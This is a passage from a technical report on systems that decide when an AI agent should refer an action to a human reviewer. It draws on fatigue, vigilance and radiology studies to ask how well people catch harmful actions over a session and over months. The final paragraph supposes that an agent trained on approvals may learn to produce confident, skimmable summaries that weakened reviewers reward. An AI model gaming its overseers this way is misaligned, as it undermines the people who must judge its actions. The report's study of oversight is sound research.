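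More data would make the prior matter much less. If the reviewer refused 75 of 100 known harmful actions, the uniform prior would give an interval of about 0.66 to 0.82, just above the level at which asking becomes worthwhile.

The 2025 experiments with EA-L2D and a comparison by Zhang and colleagues both used simulated experts. In the comparison, EA-L2D did poorly on photographs from 100 categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the counting, which does not scale well and made the system favour its own classifier. With so many categories, a small context set has few or no examples of most of them, so many estimates probably stay near the prior mean of 50 percent. The same could happen if a developer divided harmful actions into many kinds.

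Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. Their system gives the deferral rule the model's confidence in its most likely category and the person's estimated skill in that category, but not the category's name. A rule learned from people who are good at recognizing cats can then work for someone who is good at recognizing trucks. In tests on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs labelled by real people, the system improved deferral to people whose answers it had not trained on, especially those unlike the training experts.

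That is better evidence than simulation alone, but the design doesn't fit approvals well. Hiding the category names makes sense when every mistake is equally bad. In the invented example, approving a harmful action is 200 times as bad as refusing a good one, so the deferral rule has to depend on which category is "harmful".

### Learning from a few labels

*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) addresses the shortage of labels by training a model of each person on the answers they have given, then using it to fill in the missing ones. The deferral system can train on both the real and the artificial answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen object in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) that each model fits only one person, so a company with 50 reviewers would have to train 50 models.

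Ramgolam and colleagues use one model for everyone, which predicts from a person's context set whether that person would be right on each new case. During training, the model treats its predictions as real labels when their confidence is at least 95 percent. They tested it with as few as 20 real labels per expert, two for each of ten categories. As the number of labels grew, deferral quickly became almost as accurate as with a complete set of real labels.

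The ten experts were simulated, however, and their accuracy was unusually easy to learn. On the ten-category tasks, each was always right in eight categories and always wrong in the other two, so one answer per category would fully reveal where each expert was accurate. Estimating the accuracy of a real reviewer who catches two-thirds of dangerous deletions would take far more than two examples. Artificial answers can extend a pattern in a reviewer's past judgments to new cases, but they can't show how well the reviewer judges harmful actions if nobody has seen the reviewer judge one.

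### Planting test actions

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to answer about 100,000 prompts to see 100 harmful ones. The median time for the short description in the study by Hossain and colleagues was 16 seconds, and at that rate the prompts would take about 450 hours. Someone also has to find out which actions were harmful. Data on false refusals accumulate much faster, because almost all the actions are legitimate, but someone still has to check the refused ones.

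A developer can speed this up by planting test actions. These look like ordinary prompts, but nothing dangerous runs even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic's tester study planted one in each session. If one prompt in 50 is a test, the developer gets 100 known harmful examples from 5,000 reviews.

But this raises the share of harmful prompts from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than the rate for reviewers who never get tests. Planting one test in 1,000 prompts would distort the rate less but again require 100,000 reviews. The developer could instead keep planting tests at the higher rate, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which they were measured.

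Planted actions may also be easier to judge than the actions an agent refers. A developer has to be certain that a test action is harmful, so planted actions tend to be obvious, while an agent refers actions it is unsure about. In the camera-trap study, people's high average accuracy was a poor guide to how well they judged the deferred images. A reviewer's catch rate on obvious commands could be just as poor a guide to how well they judge referred actions.

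Easy checks can also miss a decline in accuracy. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second.

Context is harder to imitate. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task may stand out to a reviewer who is following the work. A developer also can't create a cumulative violation by changing one prompt, because earlier steps must lead up to it. To test whether reviewers notice that report.csv contains raw invoice rows, the developer would need a workflow in which the agent copied them there.

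Replaying past referrals with their original history would solve part of the problem, because the cases would be as hard as real ones and reviewers could see the steps that led to each action. However, reviewers would be judging somebody else's task and might not know what that user wanted.

### Which effects the models can represent

None of the experiments with expert models described here used approvals of agent actions, so we have to infer from the models' design how well they would handle missing history, hard cases and long runs of prompts.

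| Expert model | One step without its history | Hardest cases | Many requests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate per person | No | No | No |
| Confusion matrix | No | Only differences between categories | No |
| Accuracy that depends on the input | Only if the input includes what the reviewer saw | Yes, if the training data include such cases | Only if the input includes the number of earlier prompts |
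| Context set, as in Tailor and colleagues | Only if the reviewer saw the same kind of prompt in the context set | Yes, if the context set includes similar cases | Only through a new context set |
| Count for each category, as in EA-L2D | Only if the reviewer saw the same kind of prompt in the context set | Only differences between categories | Only through a new context set |

Even the simplest model, a single catch rate, can give the right average if the developer measures it under the conditions reviewers work in. A rate measured on tired reviewers who see only one step would include the effects of fatigue and missing history, but the agent couldn't use it to predict how the rate would change if the reviewer rested or saw the history.

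A richer model has the same limitation if nobody records the relevant variable. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) considers experts who use extra information W, such as their own background knowledge. Because nobody knows how much weight they give it, a model usually can't simulate their answers accurately. If w stands for any such unrecorded fact, the model can learn only the average

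$$\Pr(M=y\mid x)=\sum_w \Pr(w\mid x)\,\Pr(M=y\mid x,w)$$

Suppose half of a company's past approvals came from prompts with a short description and half from prompts with the full log, and nobody recorded which was which. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the miss rates for these two interfaces were 55.0 and 32.5 percent, so an expert model would estimate a miss rate of about 44 percent for both. In the invented example, the expected loss from asking would then appear to be 5.9, compared with 4.95 for refusing outright, so the agent would never ask. With the full log, the expected loss from asking is actually 4.87, slightly less than for refusing.

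Software can easily record which version of a prompt appeared and how many prompts came before it. A rule that accounts for reviewers getting tired would also need that count. It is harder to record whether the reviewer read the prompt. A very short response time can suggest that they didn't, but a long one may only mean that they were away from the screen.

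## Deferral rules for reviewers who tire

Two methods from 2026 account for changes in a reviewer's accuracy. FALCON counts how many cases the reviewer has already judged, and EDA-L2D tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. How useful they are depends on how people's accuracy changes during a session, and measurements of this conflict.

### Radiologists and image annotators

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops as evidence that accuracy drifts. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 percent between eight and ten in the morning and 71.7 percent between ten and noon. In approval terms, these are false refusal rates of 17 and 28 percent.

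Tiredness alone doesn't explain the rest of that study's results, because specificity returned to 81.4 percent in the middle of the afternoon before falling to 74.0 percent after four o'clock. The radiologists' success at locating cancers did not reliably change with the time of day, so the late-morning readers raised more false alarms without missing measurably more cancers. A reviewer of agent actions whose judgment changed in the same way would block more good work without letting through measurably more harm.

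Mou and colleagues also looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs with an average accuracy of 94.9 percent. Only 18 people, or 0.7 percent, lost more than 10 percentage points between their first 100 images and their last 100, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. If everyone had average accuracy, chance alone would produce a drop that large in only one or two people, so most of these declines are probably real.

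Accuracy also declined in very different ways across annotators. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15 percent accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined, and partly recovered.

### The vigilance decrement in the laboratory and at work

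*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the study of such declines to experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1948. Observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

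Newer work also supports giving people feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which people's ability to tell targets from other items fell by 1.09 standard deviations when they received no feedback, and by 0.40 when they regularly learned how they were doing. Reviewers of agent actions rarely get such feedback.

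Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about what causes the missed targets. People may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, become more reluctant to report them, or stop looking for a while. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why many experiments can't settle this. If observers raise almost no false alarms at the start, the false alarm rate can hardly fall, and growing reluctance looks the same as lost ability. The drop in catch rate among Anthropic's testers in longer sessions is just as ambiguous, because Anthropic gives no false refusal rate.

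Studies of people at work are rare and conflict with the laboratory results. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. As specialists read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The cancer detection rate did not reliably change. For about half of the women, two specialists read the same list in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the patients can't explain the drop in recalls.

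Still, the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95 percent interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8 percent, with an interval from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of 3 percent.

The Norwegian study *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) did find a decline. It analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists.

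| Position in the batch | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% |

The catch rates are too high in absolute terms, because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists had flagged. The increase in missed cancers per thousand readings was not statistically significant by itself, but the size of the decline in catch rates is compatible with the English result.

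The Norwegian radiologists seem to have become more reluctant to flag a cancer rather than less able to recognize one. Signal detection theory measures ability by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the typical evidence from a cancer and from a healthy breast. The published rates imply that d′ barely changed, from 2.83 at the 10th position to 2.82 at the 150th. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a shift in threshold as the explanation for both countries' results.

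Such a shift can raise overall accuracy while increasing the expected harm. Suppose a reviewer of agent actions had the Norwegian error rates and one action in a hundred was harmful. Between the 10th case and the 150th, overall accuracy would rise from 94.7 to 95.8 percent because most actions are fine. But with the invented losses from the start of the report, the expected loss from asking would also rise, from 2.4 to 2.6. If a deferral rule tracked only accuracy, the reviewer would appear to be improving.

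Other results depend on the task and the reader. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six experiments that contained unusually many abnormal cases. According to the summary by Backmann and colleagues, readers caught fewer abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through chest X-rays, bone X-rays and chest scans, but not through shorter series of mammograms. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study in which doctors in training found fewer lung nodules after a day of reading, while senior radiologists did as well as before. In another study, radiologists who had worked an overnight shift missed more fractures and also reported more that weren't there. A change of threshold can't produce both errors, so their ability to detect fractures had declined.

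Permission prompts, like mammograms, helpfully stay on the screen until somebody makes a decision, whereas the jumps of Mackworth's clock hand passed whether or not anyone noticed them. But the English specialists who read mammograms chose when to work and rest, and each had to read those of at least 5,000 women a year. A developer doesn't choose when an agent asks for permission and may have little practice at judging its commands.

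### A counter for fatigue

FALCON, the method of Zhang and colleagues, represents tiredness by the number of cases the reviewer has judged in the current session. This count is the workload ρ. Accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up and later falls:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if }\rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if }\rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

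The reviewer's accuracy starts at w₀, reaches w_peak after ρ̂L cases and then declines towards w_base, where L is the session length. The decline is half complete at ρ̄L cases, and k sets how steep it is. In Zhang and colleagues' first example, w₀ = 0.9, w_peak = 1, w_base = 0.7, k = 0.1, ρ̄ = 0.375 and ρ̂ = 0.05. In a session of 200 cases, accuracy therefore peaks after 10 referrals and is halfway through its decline after 75.

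| Cases referred so far | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 45 | 99% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 105 | 71% |

Most of the decline therefore happens within about 60 referrals. The counter rises by one whenever the system refers a case and stays the same when the machine decides. It never falls during a session, even after a coffee break, and resets to zero before the next session to represent a night's rest.

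Each referral now affects later ones, so comparing the reviewer with the machine one case at a time is no longer the best rule. Suppose a session alternates between hard and easy cases, with 100 of each. The machine gets 60 percent of the hard cases right and 95 percent of the easy ones. The reviewer's accuracy follows the curve above and is the same for both kinds. A system that refers a case whenever the reviewer is more accurate than the machine at that moment would refer every hard case, plus about 25 easy ones while the reviewer is most accurate.

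Each easy referral gains a few points of accuracy at the time, but it makes the reviewer's accuracy decline sooner. With the 25 extra referrals, the reviewer judges 125 cases instead of 100 and gets only about 71 percent of the last 25 right. The short-sighted system would get about 90 percent of the 200 cases right, compared with about 93 percent if it referred only the hard cases.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, which is a standard way to describe a series of choices with limits on their total cost. The state consists of the current case and the workload, and the choice is between the machine and the reviewer. The system earns a reward of 1 for every right answer, no matter who gave it. With J_r for the expected reward and J_c for the expected share of cases it refers, training looks for the policy π that solves

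$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_l<J_c(\pi)<d_u$$

For example, limits of 0.55 and 0.65 produce a system that decides about 40 percent of cases itself.

The training method is PPO-Lagrangian, a form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the system works through simulated sessions with reviewers whose fatigue curves are drawn at random. It then becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to more right answers than expected, although each update can change the policy only a little. One penalty grows when the system refers too many cases and another grows when it refers too few, until the share of cases referred settles between the upper and lower limits.

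The finished policy isn't given the individual reviewer's curve or any feedback on whether their answers were right. It relies on the counter and on its training with many different curves. A person who tires after 30 cases would therefore get the same referrals as one who tires after 100, given the same sequence of images.

### How well the counter worked

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on photographs, colon tissue, bone images and pictures that evoke emotions. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3.0 points on each of the four sets of images. They also trained every method for a particular pattern of fatigue on the photographs.

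| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage grows as reviewers tire. When Zhang and colleagues gave an older method a memory of the session but not FALCON's training, the method did better when the system referred few cases and worse when the system referred many. Planning ahead therefore seems to matter more than memory alone.

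All the reviewers in these tests were simulated, with curves of the same form that FALCON trained on. Even the paper's section called "Real-world Human Studies" involved no new participants. Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings, and used it to simulate a reviewer classifying colon tissue. FALCON again did best, which shows that it can handle one measured rate of decline, but not that a real reviewer would make better decisions with it.

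### Following the reviewer's recent answers

EDA-L2D, the method of Mou and colleagues, assumes no particular fatigue curve. It adds a time step t to Mozannar and Sontag's rule, so the system defers when

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(M_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k\Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

Only the left side changes with time, because the difficulty of the task stays the same. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking drift is useful only if the drift changes which side is larger. If the reviewer is better than the machine all day, or worse all day, tracking when they are at their worst does not help the system.

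EDA-L2D estimates the left side with a recurrent network, which processes cases in order and carries a summary from one to the next. At each step, the network receives the new case and whether the reviewer's last observed answer was right. It receives the result of every answer during training, but in use it receives results only for the cases it referred and otherwise reuses the last result it has.

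The time step counts all the cases in the sequence, including those the machine decides, so the simulated reviewer tires at the same rate whether the system refers every case or none. EDA-L2D can respond to a tired reviewer, but unlike in FALCON, referring fewer cases early does not leave the reviewer less tired for later ones.

Mou and colleagues tested it with simulated reviewers based on the three annotators whose declines had different shapes. The table gives the accuracy of the machine and reviewer together.

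| | Sharp late decline | Brief lapse | Decline and partial recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral without time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| EDA-L2D with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Feedback only every 10 images | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| No feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Feedback adds very little here. For the annotator with the sharp late decline, it adds 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.21, so the true benefit could be zero. The average benefit was 0.27 points when 30 percent of the results were wrong, 0.25 when a quarter of them arrived, and 0.15 when they arrived every ten images. Delay reduced the benefit most because late feedback described the reviewer's earlier condition.

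The simulated reviewers follow the same curve in training and testing, so the network has already learned when each annotator will do badly and needs little feedback. Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last of which could be chance. But the training curves came from those same answers, so these gains depend partly on hindsight. Nobody could have known before the session that an annotator would lapse around the hundredth image.

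Tests with unexpected changes are more informative. When Mou and colleagues lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points for five images, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points of accuracy for the three annotators. They also extended the sessions from 50 to 60 images. For the annotator who partly recovered, an unexpected 10-point drop during the ten added images left the recurrent network 1.6 points less accurate than a system that ignored time. A simpler version, which learns a separate deferral rule for each step and reuses the last rule for the added images, was still more accurate than the system that ignored time.

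In a further test, a simulated radiologist read chest X-rays over a working week, and EDA-L2D raised the system's average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues describe this result as a stress test. They exaggerated the variation in the radiologist's performance because realistic variation was too small to change any deferral decision over the week. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary fatigue in trained professionals often justifies a separate deferral rule.

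### What changes when the case is an approval

FALCON's simulated reviewer is as likely to err on an easy image as on the one the machine finds hardest. In the camera-trap experiment, however, people did far worse on the deferred images. If the reviewer in the example with 200 cases were right on only 60 percent of the hard cases, referring them would tire the reviewer without improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult cases may also be more tiring, but their counter adds one for every case. EDA-L2D's formula lets accuracy depend on the case, but its simulated reviewers' accuracy depends only on the time step.

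Both methods also use a single accuracy figure for the reviewer, so the miss rate and the false refusal rate rise together on FALCON's curve. With the curve above and the invented losses for agent actions, asking the reviewer would be better than refusing the action outright for about the first 95 referrals and worse afterwards. However, the Norwegian radiologists' miss rate rose while their false alarms fell, and the workshop radiologists' false alarms rose without a clear change in misses. A developer would therefore need a separate curve for each error rate, and nobody has measured either for approval prompts.

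Knowing exactly how the accuracy of Anthropic's testers declines during a session would not change the decision in the invented example, because at every stage refusing outright was better than asking them.

EDA-L2D has another problem with approvals because it needs feedback on whether each decision was right. Mou and colleagues removed or reversed feedback at random, but the gaps in an approval log are not random. If a reviewer approves a command that quietly leaks data, the approval looks right until somebody discovers the leak, which may never happen. The errors that matter most are therefore the most likely to enter the log as correct.

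Complete feedback could mislead the network too. If the careful reviewer from the start of the report got tired and began approving every action without reading it, their overall accuracy would rise, and a network trained to maximize accuracy would refer more actions to them.

Planted test actions would provide some harmful examples with known answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a reviewer who misses a test should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. But with one test in every 50 prompts, EDA-L2D would get only one result on a harmful action in a session of 50. Delaying its feedback by even ten images more than halved its benefit. More frequent tests would track changes in the reviewer's performance more closely but distort the catch rate more.

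Response times are easier to collect but hard to interpret, because reviewers who speed up or slow down are not necessarily judging worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But in laboratory vigilance tasks, people usually respond more slowly as they miss more targets, and the radiologists who had worked overnight also took longer. The English specialists became about a quarter faster with no measurable drop in the cancers they detected.

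In the same data, the English specialists went back to recalling more women, most of them healthy, after a break of 20 minutes or more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting specialists work without interruption for as long as they choose. When people review agent actions, greater suspicion after a break might be an improvement, because missing a harmful action can be much worse than refusing a harmless one. FALCON can't represent this effect because its reviewer never recovers during a session.

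### Skill that fades over months

Sleep can restore a reviewer's attention, but not knowledge the reviewer has stopped using. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over more of a job, their supervisors do less of it themselves and lose the practice that would help them recognize a bad action. Newcomers may never get that practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

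The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, developers' accounts of feeling distant from their own code, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how often people catch harmful agent actions after months of approving them. Reviewing can also build skill, as in the coding experiment where participants found more defects after seeing their results.

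Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The English screening specialists, who kept their skill through thousands of cases, are weak evidence against skill loss because they still did the whole job themselves. Skill loss is more likely in a developer who used to write code and now only approves it.

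Neither deferral method models skill loss. In FALCON's terms, skill loss would lower w₀, w_peak and w_base from month to month, but the system resets its counter every session and has no variable for change over months. EDA-L2D was trained on sequences of 50 photographs or, at most, one simulated week. Feedback might show that a reviewer was doing worse than expected, but not whether they were tired or had lost skill.

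A rule that adapts to fatigue might speed up the reviewer's loss of skill. When the reviewer tires, FALCON gives more cases to the machine, which makes sense for that day's accuracy but gives the person less practice. Its lower limit on referrals wouldn't solve this, because approving an action isn't practice at carrying out the task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the work without AI. A system that optimizes one session at a time would never choose this, because within a single session it only takes up time.

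They also warn that skill loss could affect the agent's behavior. If developers train the agent on approvals, reviewers who no longer understand the work may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agent may then produce more of them. A long experiment could test the first part of this chain. Two groups of reviewers would judge the same kinds of planted actions every few months, but only one group would regularly do the underlying work without an agent.
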